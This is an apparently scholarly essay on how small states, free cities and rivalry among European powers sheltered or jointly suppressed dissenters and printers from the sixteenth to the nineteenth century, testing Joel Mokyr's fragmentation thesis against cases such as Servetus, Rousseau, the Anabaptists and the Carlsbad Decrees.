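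Over the eighteenth century, officials increasingly tolerated the Protestants who remained in France, but the law did not protect them if an official or a court decided to act against them. Louis XVI recognised Protestant baptisms and marriages in 1787. Protestants regained the right to worship in public only in August 1789, during the Revolution, almost 104 years after Louis XIV had abolished it.

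## Small states and free cities as refuges

The Huguenots who escaped from France settled in Swiss cantons and small German states as well as in England and Prussia. Many of the best-known havens were too weak to compete with the strong states whose rivalry supporters of the fragmentation thesis tend to stress. Gibbon, quoted by Mokyr, counted twelve "powerful, though unequal" kingdoms and three republics in the Europe of the 1780s, followed by "a variety of smaller, though independent, states". How much of the sheltering those smaller states did matters because a few large rivals could remain after all the small states between them had disappeared.

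### Basel and Geneva

Basel joined the Swiss Confederation in 1501 and had a university and some of Europe's best printers. Erasmus moved there from Leuven in 1521 to escape theologians who attacked his way of reading scripture, though Mokyr doubts that they ever seriously threatened him. The city's tolerance had limits. When Johannes Oporinus began printing a Latin Qur'an in 1542, the city council seized the sheets and briefly jailed him. Luther, who wanted Christians to read the Qur'an so that they could refute it, wrote to the council in support of the edition. The council released it on condition that it did not name Basel and was not sold there.

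Geneva turned Protestant in 1536 and became a centre of Calvinist printing for France. Robert Estienne, formerly printer to the French king, moved there around 1550 after years of trouble with the Paris theologians over his Bibles. Geneva's rulers were no kinder than the French to people who disagreed with them, and they burned Servetus in 1553. A few months later in Basel, Sebastian Castellio, a scholar who had left Geneva after quarrelling with Calvin, published an attack on the killing of heretics. He used a false name and gave the place of publication as Magdeburg. Neither city was tolerant by modern standards, but they enforced somewhat different orthodoxies, and an author could move between them in a few days.

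### Spinoza and the Dutch cities

The Dutch Republic was a small state but a great power. It had about two million people and far less land than England, but its fleet burned English warships in the Medway in 1667. It was a league of provinces in which cities largely governed themselves, so a printer's safety depended heavily on local magistrates.

Amsterdam's magistrates could be harsh. Adriaan Koerbagh, a doctor and lawyer in the city, attacked the doctrine of the Trinity in Dutch, which ordinary people could read. He fled to Culemborg, a small lordship outside Amsterdam's jurisdiction, and then to Leiden, where officers caught him in 1668. The magistrates sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he died there the next year.

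Baruch Spinoza published his *Theological-Political Treatise* in Amsterdam in 1670. He argued that people should study the Bible as a human document, and that a state endangers its own peace when it suppresses the freedom to philosophise. He wrote in Latin and left his name off the book. His publisher, Jan Rieuwertsz, put "Hamburg" on the title page, which Mokyr's VoxEU column describes as a way to mislead censors. Readers soon guessed the author, so the false imprint cannot have deceived everyone for long. But it may have given Amsterdam's magistrates an excuse not to act, since the book had supposedly been published in another city.

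Church councils complained about the *Treatise* from 1670, but the province of Holland banned it only in 1674, two years after a French invasion had brought down the relatively tolerant government of Johan de Witt. By then copies were circulating under the titles of medical and historical works. Spinoza had meanwhile asked a friend to stop a Dutch translation because he feared it would provoke a ban. The Republic thus left him freer to reach scholars across Europe than ordinary Dutch readers.

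### The presses just outside France

By the eighteenth century, there were publishers all along France's borders. The historian Robert Darnton (2012), in *Review of The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe*, describes a crescent of them from Amsterdam and Brussels through the Rhineland and Switzerland to Avignon, which belonged to the pope. They sold cheap pirated editions and books that could not pass the French censors.

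Bouillon, a tiny duchy in the Ardennes, gained its publishing business because neighbouring Liège had expelled it. Pierre Rousseau, a French journalist unrelated to the philosopher, edited the pro-Enlightenment *Journal encyclopédique* in Liège until 1759, when the prince-bishop withdrew permission after theologians complained. Officials in Brussels also refused him, but the duke of Bouillon admitted him in 1760. The duchy was under French protection, so the journal could stay only as long as France tolerated it.

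Historians know most about the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, or STN, because its business records survive, including more than 50,000 letters. It sold printed sheets rather than bound books, which made banned works easier to hide. According to The New York Review of Books, porters carried some bales over the mountains, while the firm's agents hid other illegal sheets under legal ones and bribed customs inspectors not to look closely. Sheets of a pornographic novel might travel under those of the Bible. Captured smugglers could be branded and sent to the galleys. The STN's salesman Jean-François Favarger faced much less danger. He carried no banned books when he spent five months in 1778 visiting booksellers in central and southern France, taking orders and trying to collect debts.

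The firm called anything the police might seize "philosophical." One of its catalogues listed Rousseau's *Social Contract* under that heading alongside pornography and slanders against Louis XV. Darnton used the firm's papers and other sources to compile a list of 720 illegal titles. The most popular included a novel set in the year 2440 and a scandalous biography of the king's last mistress.

Historians dispute how much of this trade reached French readers. Burrows and Curran, in *How Swiss was the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel?*, used the account books to trace more than 400,000 copies. Clients in Switzerland took 39 per cent, those in France just under 37 per cent, and those elsewhere about 24 per cent. They conclude that the STN was much more than a print shop across the French border. Darnton replies that many of these clients were wholesalers. The firm's main customer in The Hague,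 for example, sold most of his books in France and England, but the database records them all as Dutch sales. Burrows and Curran also acknowledge that many books sent to Geneva and Lausanne went farther. The 37 per cent is therefore better read as a minimum for France.

Neuchâtel could annoy France because its ruler was the king of Prussia, a powerful Protestant several hundred miles away. When its ruling family died out in 1707, its estates had chosen the Prussian king over several French claimants. *Dissemination Studies*, from the FBTEE database project, describes the STN as protected by Frederick II of Prussia, but that protection did not extend to the firm's customers. In June 1783 the French government ordered that all imported books go to Paris for inspection, wherever their buyers lived. Darnton writes that this and related measures virtually closed the French market to Swiss publishers.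 The STN suspended payments in 1784 and had stopped printing by 1789. France could obstruct the fifth condition, the work's return to readers, at its own customs posts without having to threaten Neuchâtel.

### Rousseau's expulsions

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a citizen of Geneva living near Paris, published *The Social Contract* and *Émile* in the spring of 1762. *Émile*, a book on education, defended a natural religion that did not rely on miracles or church authority. In June the high court in Paris ordered his arrest. Ten days later Geneva's governing council condemned both books and ordered his arrest if he came home. Over the next five years he had to move repeatedly.

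| Place | Government | Rousseau's stay | Why he left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montmorency | France | Until June 1762 | The Paris court ordered his arrest |
| Yverdon | Bern | June–July 1762 | Bern expelled him |
| Môtiers | Neuchâtel, under Prussia's king | July 1762–September 1765 | Villagers stoned his house |
| St Peter's Island | Bern | September–October 1765 | Bern expelled him again |
| England | Britain | January 1766–May 1767 | He quarrelled with his host, David Hume, and feared a plot |

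Geneva's councillors had good reason to please France, which had mediated a civil conflict in the city in 1738 and guaranteed the settlement. They also had their own reasons to act against Rousseau. Citizens were challenging the council's power, and he had just written that sovereignty belongs to the whole people. Bern's ruling aristocrats were unlikely to welcome that argument either. It is hard to tell how far foreign pressure, rather than local fear, explains how Geneva and Bern treated him.

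King Frederick continued to let Rousseau live in Môtiers, and the governor befriended him, but the village pastor turned against him and the congregation followed. From a distance, Frederick could protect Rousseau from seizure by France and Geneva but not from his neighbours' hostility.

Outside force played a clearer part in Geneva in 1782, when the citizens overthrew the council and troops from France, Savoy and Bern marched in to restore it. The Genevan radicals lost control of the city even though they could print in Neuchâtel. Darnton identifies one of the STN's most widely distributed titles, with 8,428 copies, as a pamphlet the firm printed for them that year.

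Rousseau returned to France in 1767 under a false name. The order for his arrest still stood, but officials left him alone, and he lived in Paris from 1770 until shortly before his death in 1778.

### Voltaire at Ferney

Voltaire had learned not to rely on a single powerful host. He joined Frederick's court at Potsdam in 1750, then mocked the president of the Berlin academy in a pamphlet, and Frederick had the hangman burn it. When Voltaire left in 1753, Prussian agents detained him for several weeks in Frankfurt over a volume of the king's private poems. Frankfurt was a free imperial city where Prussia had no jurisdiction, but its magistrates let the agents hold him.

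Voltaire moved to Geneva in 1755, where the pastors objected to his private theatre. In 1758 he bought Ferney, an estate a few kilometres away in France. Mokyr explains that there he was free of Geneva's rules on theatres and close enough to the border to escape if the French came for him. Voltaire wrote that philosophers should keep two or three burrows because of the dogs that chase them.

In July 1766, the French authorities executed a young nobleman, the chevalier de La Barre, for blasphemy and burned a copy of Voltaire's *Philosophical Dictionary* with his body. Voltaire crossed into Bernese territory for a few weeks and thought about moving to Cleves, a Prussian possession on the Rhine. Geneva would have been a poor choice, since its council had burned the same book in 1764. Moving between jurisdictions worked for him because they were small and close together, and because he was rich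 enough to own houses in more than one of them.

### England and Prussia

The large havens were better at resisting pressure, the fourth condition. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie fled to the Dutch Republic and published *Man a Machine* there in 1747. The book argued that the body produces thought, and it offended even the Dutch. He had to leave Leiden, and Frederick, the king of Prussia, gave him a post in Berlin. No church council could force Frederick to give him up, and La Mettrie stayed there until he died in 1751.

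England stopped requiring a licence before printing in 1695, and its navy kept foreign armies away. It had been less safe in 1683, when John Locke fled to the Dutch Republic and hid there under a false name while the English government asked for his arrest. In Prussia, a dissenter's position depended on who was king and on staying in his favour. Wolff and Voltaire both found that a king strong enough to defy any other ruler could also turn on them.

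Mokyr cites Claude-Adrien Helvétius as someone who took refuge in both countries after the French authorities condemned and burned his book *De l'Esprit*. But Helvétius first signed retractions and stayed in France. He visited England in 1764 and Potsdam in 1765, some years after the danger had passed. His case shows that a rich author could recant and wait, so it is weak evidence for the value of either refuge.

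### What kept small havens independent

Small states survived partly because each large neighbour preferred a weak state on its border to a rival's troops. France's Catholic kings banned books from Calvin's Geneva, but in 1579 France joined Bern and Solothurn in guaranteeing the city's safety, because none of them wanted the duke of Savoy to have it. Savoy tried to take the city by night in 1602 and failed.

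The law of the Holy Roman Empire also helped protect small states in Germany. Free cities and minor princes held their rights directly from the emperor and could sue a stronger neighbour in the imperial courts. Emperors had a motive to defend these small states, which were useful allies against the big princes. But the courts could not stop an army, and in 1681 Louis XIV seized Strasbourg, the free city where Bernegger had translated Galileo's *Dialogue* half a century earlier.

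Powerful neighbours also had a commercial reason for restraint. Amsterdam and Geneva lent money to foreign governments, and sacking either city would have ended the loans. Terrain made conquest harder. The Swiss had mountains and experienced soldiers, and the Dutch stopped the French army in 1672 by flooding their own fields.

These protections failed once one power dominated its neighbours. Between 1795 and 1806 French armies and diplomacy turned the Dutch Republic into a client state, annexed Geneva, ended Venice's independence and brought down the Holy Roman Empire. Germany had about fifty free cities in 1789 and four after the settlement of 1815.

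### Self-governing cities and creative people

Basel and Neuchâtel might be exceptions. Serafinelli and Tabellini (2022), in *Creativity over time and space*, tested the value of local self-government on a much larger scale. They matched 21,906 notable artists, scholars, scientists and business people with the European cities where they were born or died between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries. They examined what happened when a city became a commune, meaning it gained a participatory government with some autonomy from church, state or feudal lord.

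Their comparison follows each city over time and controls for population, universities, the creativity of nearby cities, and changes that affected all of Europe in the same century. After a city became a commune, births of notable people per head were about 26 per cent higher, or roughly 0.7 extra births per century in an average city, and the inflow of notable people from elsewhere almost doubled. Births had not been rising unusually fast before the change, and neither population nor wages predicted these births.

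Merchants who were growing richer and more ambitious might have both turned their city into a commune and hired more artists. To account for this, Serafinelli and Tabellini used the share of other cities in the same region that were communes as an instrument. Self-government often spread in regional waves, for example when the pope and the emperor were fighting and neither could control the towns of northern Italy. With this instrument, the estimated increase in births rises to about 47 per cent. The estimate relies on the assumption that these waves affected a city's creativity only through its own government, but trade could have spread across a region in the same way.

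The study is stronger evidence for the benefits of local autonomy than for those of small sovereign states. About half the observations are of communes and 63 per cent are of cities under a large state, so at least 13 per cent must be both. English towns, for instance, ran many of their own affairs under a strong king. Rule by a large state was associated with fewer notable births, but the association disappears once the estimates account for creativity in neighbouring cities. The study also measures fame rather than dissent. Serafinelli and Tabellini state that communes protected people from censorship, but they do not measure this, and a city that burned heretics could still produce many famous painters.

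### If only large powers remain

Small states and great-power rivalry are complementary explanations, because cities and minor states did much of the sheltering and printing while rivalry between their neighbours kept them independent. The earlier model assumes that each ruler suppresses an idea nine times in ten. If rulers decided independently, Gibbon's fifteen kingdoms and republics would all suppress it about 21 per cent of the time, while the five great powers of the later eighteenth century (Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia) would all do so 59 per cent of the time. This comparison overstates the protection lost without small states if they merely copied a stronger neighbour, but Basel, Neuchâtel and Bouillon often did not.

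Dissenters would also have found it harder to take refuge in a Europe of large powers. Borders would have been farther apart, so fewer people could have kept a second house across one, and smugglers would have had to carry books farther. An exile who displeased his host would have had few other places to go. The remaining havens would have been stronger, but each would have had more to gain from a bargain with the government that wanted the exile back.

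Napoleon's empire came close to this situation. In 1810 his police destroyed the Paris edition of Germaine de Staël's *On Germany*, which praised German culture and ignored his victories. She was living at Coppet, on the Swiss shore of Lake Geneva, but the prefect of Geneva, by then a French city, kept her under watch. In May 1812 she escaped and travelled to England through Austria, Russia and Sweden, because France controlled the direct routes. A London publisher issued the book in 1813.

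## When rival states suppressed the same people

Germaine de Staël could escape Napoleon's police because Russia, Sweden and Britain were still outside his control. Other dissenters faced several independent governments that all wanted to silence them. These cases are the hardest for Mokyr's theory of coordination failure. He writes in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that authorities "could not agree on who were heretics and what to do about them" (quoted in The Roots of Progress' *Religious freedom and the Enlightenment*), but they did agree on a few doctrines.

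### Servetus in Vienne and Geneva

Miguel Servetus, a Spanish physician, rejected the Trinity and infant baptism. He published his first attack on the Trinity in 1531, then lived in France under a false name and became doctor to the archbishop of Vienne, near Lyon. In January 1553 a printer in Vienne secretly produced about a thousand copies of his *Restoration of Christianity*, which gave only the author's initials.

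Guillaume de Trie, a Protestant in Geneva, exposed Servetus in a letter to a Catholic cousin in Lyon. When the inquisitor there wanted proof, de Trie sent letters that Servetus had written to Calvin, and said Calvin had been reluctant to hand them over. The authorities in Vienne arrested Servetus in April, but he escaped within days. In June they sentenced him to death in his absence and burned his effigy with his books.

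In August he stopped in Geneva, where someone recognised him. Vienne asked for him back, but the Genevans refused because they wanted to try him themselves. They consulted Zurich, Bern, Basel and Schaffhausen, which all condemned his views. The Genevans burned him on 27 October.

The two cities were enemies in religion, but both had inherited the same doctrine of the Trinity and the same Roman law. The emperor Justinian's code made denying the Trinity and repeating baptism capital crimes, and Protestant jurists respected it as much as Catholic ones.

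Mokyr points out that Geneva condemned Servetus for his religious doctrines, not his science. But his book also contained the first printed European account of how blood passes through the lungs. Only three copies survive, and hardly anyone noticed the passage until the 1690s. Anatomists learned of this circulation from the Italian Realdo Colombo, who described it in 1559. Servetus's theology fared better, since churches that rejected the Trinity formed in Poland and Transylvania in the 1560s.

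### The Anabaptists and the Diet of Speyer

The Anabaptists, or "rebaptisers", believed that only adults who had chosen the faith should be baptised. Many also refused to swear oaths or carry arms. The first group formed in Zurich in January 1525, and two years later the city's Protestant council drowned one of its leaders, Felix Manz. The Catholic Habsburgs were already hunting Anabaptists in Austria.

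In April 1529 the imperial diet at Speyer made rebaptism punishable by death throughout the Empire, without a prior hearing in a church court. Anyone who recanted promptly could receive a pardon, except leaders and those who relapsed. Anabaptists who escaped to another territory were to face punishment there, and those who won a pardon had to stay where officials could watch them.

At the same diet, the Catholic majority voted to enforce the Edict of Worms against Luther's followers. A group of princes and fourteen cities made the formal protest that gave Protestants their name, but they accepted the law against the Anabaptists. In the earlier model, c among these rulers was low for Luther's ideas and very high for adult baptism.

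Claus-Peter Clasen, in *Anabaptism: A Social History* (1972), counted 845 certain or probable executions of Anabaptists between 1525 and 1618 in Switzerland, Austria and southern and central Germany. Estimates for all of Europe, including the Low Countries, mostly range from about 2,000 to 4,000. Catholic governments carried out the large majority, so governments that agreed on the law did not enforce it equally. Landgrave Philip of Hesse, a leading Protestant prince, refused to execute anyone for belief alone, and Strasbourg usually expelled Anabaptists instead of killing them.

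Doctrine was only part of the reason for this agreement. The Peasants' War of 1525 had frightened rulers of both confessions, and people who refused to swear an oath to their lord looked like rebels. In 1534 militant Anabaptists confirmed these fears by seizing the city of Münster. Its Catholic prince-bishop besieged it with help from Philip of Hesse and retook it the next year.

The Anabaptists' main haven was Moravia, where noble landowners wanted skilled farmers and craftsmen and often ignored their Habsburg king's orders to expel them. Their communities there grew to perhaps 20,000 people by the end of the sixteenth century. After the Habsburgs crushed the Bohemian revolt in 1620 and broke the nobles' power, they expelled the Anabaptists in 1622. Dutch Anabaptists, by then called Mennonites, had won toleration in the 1570s, after the northern provinces rebelled against Spain.

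### How Ochino ran out of hosts

Bernardino Ochino, the Italian preacher who kept losing his protectors, had headed the Capuchin order before he fled Italy in 1542. He was preacher to the Italians in Augsburg between his stays in Geneva and England. He left Augsburg in January 1547, when the city submitted to Charles V, who wanted him handed over.

Zurich made Ochino pastor to a congregation of Italian exiles in 1555. In 1563 he published a set of dialogues. In one, a defender of polygamy had much the better arguments, and others raised doubts about the Trinity. Zurich expelled him that winter, when he was in his seventies and had four children with him. Basel also refused to take him in. He went to Poland, but in August 1564 the king ordered all non-Catholic foreign preachers to leave. Plague killed three of his children before he died a few months later.

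Ochino lost one refuge to an army, one to Mary Tudor's accession in England, one to Protestant doctrine in Zurich and one to papal pressure on Poland. These events were mostly separate, and no treaty connected them, but Zurich and Rome were both defending beliefs that Catholics and Protestants shared. Mokyr cites a Catholic writer's remark that Ochino's books "excite disgust in heretics themselves", yet counts him among his ten successful rebels. Ochino stayed alive and published for more than twenty years after his flight, but by the end every host had turned him out.

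### The Carlsbad Decrees

After Napoleon's defeat, governments began to coordinate deliberately. The German Confederation, which replaced the Holy Roman Empire in 1815, brought together thirty-nine states under the leadership of Catholic Austria and Protestant Prussia. In March 1819 a student named Karl Sand murdered August von Kotzebue, a conservative playwright who had mocked the student movement for German unity. Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, used the murder to persuade the larger states to act together. Their ministers met at Carlsbad in August, and the Confederation's assembly in Frankfurt adopted their proposals on 20 September.

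The decrees had three main parts:

- **Press:** newspapers, periodicals and anything of up to twenty printed sheets, or about 320 pages, needed a censor's approval before publication.
- **Universities:** each university had a government commissioner to watch what its staff taught. If one state dismissed a professor for subversive teaching, no other could hire him.
- **Investigation:** a central commission in Mainz gathered evidence of revolutionary plots across the Confederation.

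The ban on hiring dismissed professors would have stopped Christian Wolff from moving from Prussia to a new post in Marburg. The press law also made each government answerable to the others. Longer books escaped advance censorship, but according to the text on demokratiegeschichte.eu, if another state had cause to complain about such a book, the government receiving the complaint had to act against the author or publisher in its own name. Governments could choose how to enforce the law, as long as they fully achieved its purpose.

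The press law was supposed to last five years. In 1824 the assembly extended it indefinitely, and it was still in force when revolution broke out in 1848.

In 1831 Baden's parliament debated a freer press law. According to the Landtagsblatt's *Mittheilungen aus den Verhandlungen der Stände des Großherzogthums Baden im Jahr 1831*, a deputy named Aschbach wanted one clause struck out because he thought it still contained censorship in substance, though not in name. The law passed, but it allowed more freedom than Austria and Prussia would accept from a neighbour. In July 1832 the Confederation's assembly declared it incompatible with federal press law, and Baden's government withdrew it.

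The decrees worked less well outside the Confederation. Joseph Görres, a journalist whom Prussia wanted to arrest, fled to Strasbourg in 1819. Heinrich Heine moved to Paris in 1831, after a revolution had given France a more liberal king. German publishers in Switzerland sent banned works back across the border. In 1843 one firm, in Zurich and Winterthur, mocked the page limit by titling a collection of radical writing *Twenty-One Sheets from Switzerland*, but German governments banned it anyway.

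Cooperation sometimes failed inside the Confederation too. In 1827 the king of Bavaria gave Görres a professorship in Munich, though by then Görres was a Catholic conservative and much less of a threat.

The system ended because the governments that enforced it lost control of their capitals. In March 1848, as uprisings spread through Germany, the Confederation's assembly allowed member states to abolish censorship, and in April it repealed the exceptional laws. Metternich had already fled Vienna, and he took refuge in London.

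### The Swiss restrictions of 1823

Switzerland lay outside the Confederation, so it was an obvious refuge for people the decrees had driven out. Wilhelm de Wette, a theologian whom Prussia had dismissed for writing a sympathetic letter to Sand's mother, became a professor in Basel in 1822. Karl Follen, a leader of the radical students, also taught there. Austria, Prussia and Russia complained about the refugees and about Swiss newspapers that criticised foreign governments.

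Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, reports that on 22 May 1823 the Marquess of Lansdowne asked in the House of Lords about a rumoured treaty for an Austrian military occupation of Switzerland. He could not confirm that the treaty existed, and Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, said he had first heard the rumour half an hour earlier. The exchange shows why a small country might have taken diplomatic complaints seriously, although it does not show that Austria planned to invade.

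On 14 July 1823 the Swiss Diet, the assembly of the cantons' envoys, asked the cantons to keep their newspapers from offending friendly powers and to keep out foreigners who had fled their own countries after political offences. The Diet had no police of its own, so enforcement depended on the cantons. Zurich approved detailed rules in October, and its *Beschluß und Verordnung des Kleinen Raths vom 9. Weinmonath 1823* sent them to the cantonal police commission and all the district governors.

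The Diet's decision lapsed unless it was renewed each year. The *Offizielle Sammlung der das Schweizerische Staatsrecht betreffenden Aktenstücke*, the official collection of Swiss public law, records renewals in July 1824, 1825 and 1826. Basel refused early demands to surrender Follen but gave way in 1824, and he left for the United States, where he later taught German at Harvard. De Wette kept his chair, though Prussia forbade its subjects to study at Basel.

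The Diet let the restrictions lapse in 1829, and over the next two years liberal movements took power in many cantons and introduced freedom of the press. But Switzerland's neighbours were still stronger, and they renewed their demands after the Italian revolutionary Giuseppe Mazzini led a raid into Savoy from Swiss soil in 1834. In 1836 the Diet agreed to expel refugees who had abused their asylum. Mazzini moved to London.

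### Three causes of correlated suppression

Vienne and Geneva both sentenced Servetus mainly because they shared an orthodoxy. Each court would have condemned him on its own, without a treaty between them. More states of the same kind would not have helped him. He needed a government that held a different doctrine or had stopped enforcing one, and in 1553 such governments were very hard to find.

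The Carlsbad Decrees came from a shared fear of revolution. Austria and Prussia had different religions and competed for influence in Germany, but both expected to lose if a revolution succeeded. This kind of fear can spread faster than doctrine. The German governments agreed on the decrees within six months of one murder. The fear can also disappear quickly when a government changes, as it did in France in 1830.

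Pressure from stronger states explains most of what happened in Switzerland in 1823 and in Baden in 1832. A weaker government could give in without sharing the belief or the fear if it concluded that a few exiles or newspapers were not worth a quarrel. In these cases the fourth condition, the host's ability to resist, failed, and it was most likely to fail when the powerful neighbours agreed with one another. Geneva could survive between France and Savoy because they were rivals, but the Swiss of 1823 had no great power willing to take their side against the rest. Even a strong host may give up refugees to please an ally, as Britain and the United States did with many Soviet citizens after 1945.

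Most cases had more than one of these causes. Anabaptists rejected doctrines that rival states shared, and they also frightened rulers. Ochino lost one refuge because of his doctrines and another because of pressure on his hosts.

### Dissenters with no haven

Almost every kind of dissenter had a haven at some time between 1500 and 1850, but several had none when they most needed one. Someone who openly denied the Trinity in the 1540s had almost nowhere safe to go, and the antitrinitarian churches of Poland and Transylvania formed only after Servetus had been executed. An Anabaptist family in 1530 could try Moravia, but from the Rhineland they would have had to cross most of the Empire to get there.

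Open atheists waited longest for a state that would protect them. Even Poland, long one of Europe's more tolerant countries, beheaded the nobleman Kazimierz Łyszczyński in 1689 for an unpublished treatise denying God's existence. Edinburgh hanged a student, Thomas Aikenhead, for blasphemy in 1697. Spinoza and Bayle denied being atheists, which was probably necessary even in the Dutch Republic. La Mettrie's welcome in Berlin in 1748 is one of the first clear cases of a ruler sheltering a man known mainly for materialism.

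Nineteenth-century political exiles were better off. Britain expelled none of them between 1823 and the end of the century, and the United States was also open to those who could pay for the voyage.

### Were the victims exceptions?

Mokyr regards Servetus and the other executed thinkers as exceptions, victims of a "retreating and ultimately doomed reactionary force". He is probably right about scientists, since rival governments rarely agreed to kill anyone for a theory about nature, but the claim is much harder to accept for religious dissenters. Clasen's 845 executed Anabaptists equal about 70 per cent of the number of people in Mokyr's database (1,185). Mokyr says his list of successful rebels excludes people whose main contribution was theological, so it is a poor guide to the fate of heretics in general.

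His remark that the victims had been careless fits Servetus, who had sent Calvin his manuscript and then stopped in Calvin's city, but not the Anabaptists. Parents who refused to have a baby baptised could hardly hide it from their neighbours, and Zurich began keeping baptismal registers in 1526 partly to find such families.

Mokyr's other writings also suggest that reaction was not doomed. In *Progress, Useful Knowledge and the Origins of the Industrial Revolution* (2013), he calls the victory of those who believed in progress "far from pre-ordained". In a passage from *A Culture of Growth* quoted in a 2017 review by Tim Bray, a software developer, Mokyr writes that "fairly minor rewrites of history" could have given Europe "an obscurantist Catholic regime" dominated by Jesuits. He adds that the survival of relatively tolerant institutions in Britain and the Low Countries was not inevitable,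 since such outcomes depended on battles, dynastic arrangements and the preferences of powerful individuals.

The two positions are compatible if suppression was bound to fail only while Europe stayed divided, and if that division depended on luck. Some of the historical changes needed to undo it are easy to imagine. Maurice of Saxony might have stayed loyal to Charles V in 1552, or Louis XIV might have taken Amsterdam in 1672. Either change could have closed an important haven for dissenters.

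But a Catholic victory would not by itself have put Europe under one censor. Catholic France sheltered Campanella from Catholic Spain, and Spanish censors ignored the passages in Copernicus that Rome wanted corrected. Mokyr's Jesuit regime would also have required the Catholic monarchs to stop competing with one another, which is more than a minor change to history.

The Carlsbad Decrees suggest a more plausible way for reaction to win, since they required neither a conquest nor a common church and lasted more than 28 years. Their greatest weakness was that Britain, and later France, stayed outside the system. Britain's government also feared revolution, and in December 1819 Parliament passed the Six Acts, which restricted public meetings and taxed cheap political papers. Until 1826 ministers could also deport foreigners, but they rarely used this power against the exiles whom other governments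 wanted silenced.

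## Scholars in many states who shared one readership

Heinrich Heine could keep writing for Germans from Paris because readers in every state of the German Confederation shared a written language. If each state had used its own, exile would still have protected Heine, but few people outside his home state could have read him. Mokyr and Baechler therefore hold that political division helps dissent only when a banned idea has an audience that extends beyond any one ruler's territory.

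Part of Mokyr's argument is that a larger audience makes a new theory more worth working out, since the effort is the same whether ten people read it or ten thousand. Suppose a printer needs 500 buyers to cover the cost of an edition, and each of ten states has 100. If scholars in all ten read the same language, the printer has 1,000 possible buyers, and a ban in the author's own state still leaves 900. If each state reads only its own language, the printer has just 100 possible buyers and turns the book down even without a ban.

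Mokyr's claim that divided regions such as India and Africa lacked this unity is open to doubt, because scholars at many Indian courts shared Sanskrit or Persian, and other divided parts of Asia also had common learned languages. If unity also requires printing, a postal service and a habit of public argument, the claim is hard to test, because early modern Europe is almost the only case that qualifies.

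A shared culture can also hurt dissenters. Gibbon thought Europe's states benefited from their "general resemblance of religion, language, and manners". A common language gave Servetus readers in several countries, but a common religion led both Vienne and Geneva to condemn him. In the earlier model, a shared readership helps meet the fifth condition, while shared beliefs raise c. Dissenters do best where scholars read the same books and rulers hold different creeds, and Europe came closer to that after the Reformation.

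### How the Republic of Letters worked

The Republic of Letters was the network of scholars across Europe who exchanged letters, books and criticism regardless of borders. In *A Sketch Map of a Lost Continent*, the historian Anthony Grafton traces the phrase to the fifteenth century and the community to about 1500, when Erasmus led a group of scholars who wanted to reform the Church and the universities. The Republic's members wrote mainly in Latin until about 1650, after which French gradually replaced it in most journals.

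The network depended on the post. In a review of *A Culture of Growth* for the Independent Institute, the economic historian Mark Koyama writes that the de Tasso family organised a postal system in Italy in the fifteenth century, which spread into the Holy Roman Empire in the sixteenth. By the seventeenth century, scholars in different countries could write to each other regularly. Correspondents were supposed to reply within a reasonable time, credit any information they used, and call each other friends, even if their churches were hostile to each other. A young man with good Latin and a letter of introduction could expect a polite welcome from a famous scholar he had never met.

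Journals brought the same news to people who knew no famous scholars. The *Journal des sçavans* in Paris and the *Philosophical Transactions* in London both began in 1665, and Bayle's journal followed in 1684. Rome had banned Spinoza's books, but accounts of his arguments still reached Naples, where the philosopher Giambattista Vico learned about Spinoza and Locke mainly from Latin journals printed in the Dutch Republic. Academies such as the Royal Society in London gave experimenters a place to test and criticise each other's claims.

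The main reward was reputation, and a dispute of 1610 shows how scholars won it. In March, Galileo announced in a book printed in Venice that he had seen four moons circling Jupiter. He demonstrated his telescope in Bologna in April but did not convince the astronomers there. Kepler, a Lutheran who served the Catholic emperor in Prague, wrote a long letter of support within two weeks of receiving the book and published the letter in May, although he had no telescope good enough to check the claim. In June, Martin Horky, a student in Bologna, published an attack on Galileo. Kepler saw the moons himself at the end of August, and the Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed them in December.

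As Grafton explains, praise from a distant authority helped a scholar against critics close to home. It also helped him find employers. The Medici gave Galileo his court post that July.

A scholar's reputation could meet the third condition by giving a foreign ruler a reason to admit him. Jan Comenius, a Moravian Protestant who wrote a leading Latin textbook, fled the Thirty Years War and later conflicts and found hosts in Poland, England, Hungary and Amsterdam. Louis XIV paid the Dutch Protestant Christiaan Huygens to work in Paris from 1666, and Huygens stayed even when France invaded his country in 1672.

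### Castellio's argument against persecution

Galileo broke no law when he announced his discovery of Jupiter's moons in 1610. Sebastian Castellio's book against the killing of heretics, printed in Basel in 1554, is a better test of whether rival states protected dissent, because its argument offended almost every government in Europe.

Castellio worked with friends in Basel and exiles from France and the Low Countries to collect passages against religious coercion from early Christian and contemporary writers, and he added arguments of his own. He wrote that a persecuted man is either right, in which case nobody should harm him, or wrong, in which case others should forgive him. Theodore Beza, Calvin's ally and later successor, published a reply the same year defending the punishment of heretics.

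Castellio also wrote a direct answer to Calvin, but it was still in manuscript when he died in 1563. It was first printed in the Dutch Republic in 1612, when Protestants there were arguing with one another about toleration. Bayle gave Castellio an article in his *Dictionary* in 1697, and in the 1760s Voltaire made a similar case against persecution during the Calas affair.

Grafton writes that Castellio's book won few adherents at first, though his ideas reached Montaigne and, it seems, a few rulers, including William of Orange and Elizabeth of England. It is hard to know how much he influenced Bayle and Voltaire, who had plenty of persecution in their own times to react to. The network preserved his answer to Calvin for 58 years until a printer would take it, but nobody knows how many similar manuscripts it failed to preserve.

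### Counting the letters

Historians have tried to map this network from surviving correspondence. *Digging Into the Enlightenment* (Edelstein and Findlen, 2011) describes early results from Stanford University's Mapping the Republic of Letters project. Voltaire's correspondence contains about 19,000 letters, but the project could map only about 13 per cent of them because the records for the rest lacked places or dates. He sent roughly 16,000 of the letters and received only 3,000, evidently because his correspondents kept his letters more carefully than he or his heirs kept theirs.

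The maps also raise doubts about how united the Republic was. Locke's correspondents were mostly English and Dutch, while Voltaire's were spread across the Continent. Big Think describes Locke's network as a set of small circles with little contact between them. That apparent lack of contact may partly reflect the sources, since one man's papers would rarely include the letters his friends sent each other. People could also read the same books and journals without corresponding.

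Oxford's catalogue, Early Modern Letters Online, combines many separate collections, and its editors warn that it may count some letters twice. In *The Measure of the Archive*, Ryan and Ahnert (2021) found 100,277 letters in the catalogue, linking 13,333 people. British and Dutch history is heavily represented, and letters from two periods of about ten years, 1634–1644 and 1664–1673, make up 22.5 per cent of the total. Some gaps are permanent. In 1656 Polish Catholic forces burned the town of Leszno, where Comenius was living, and destroyed most of his papers.

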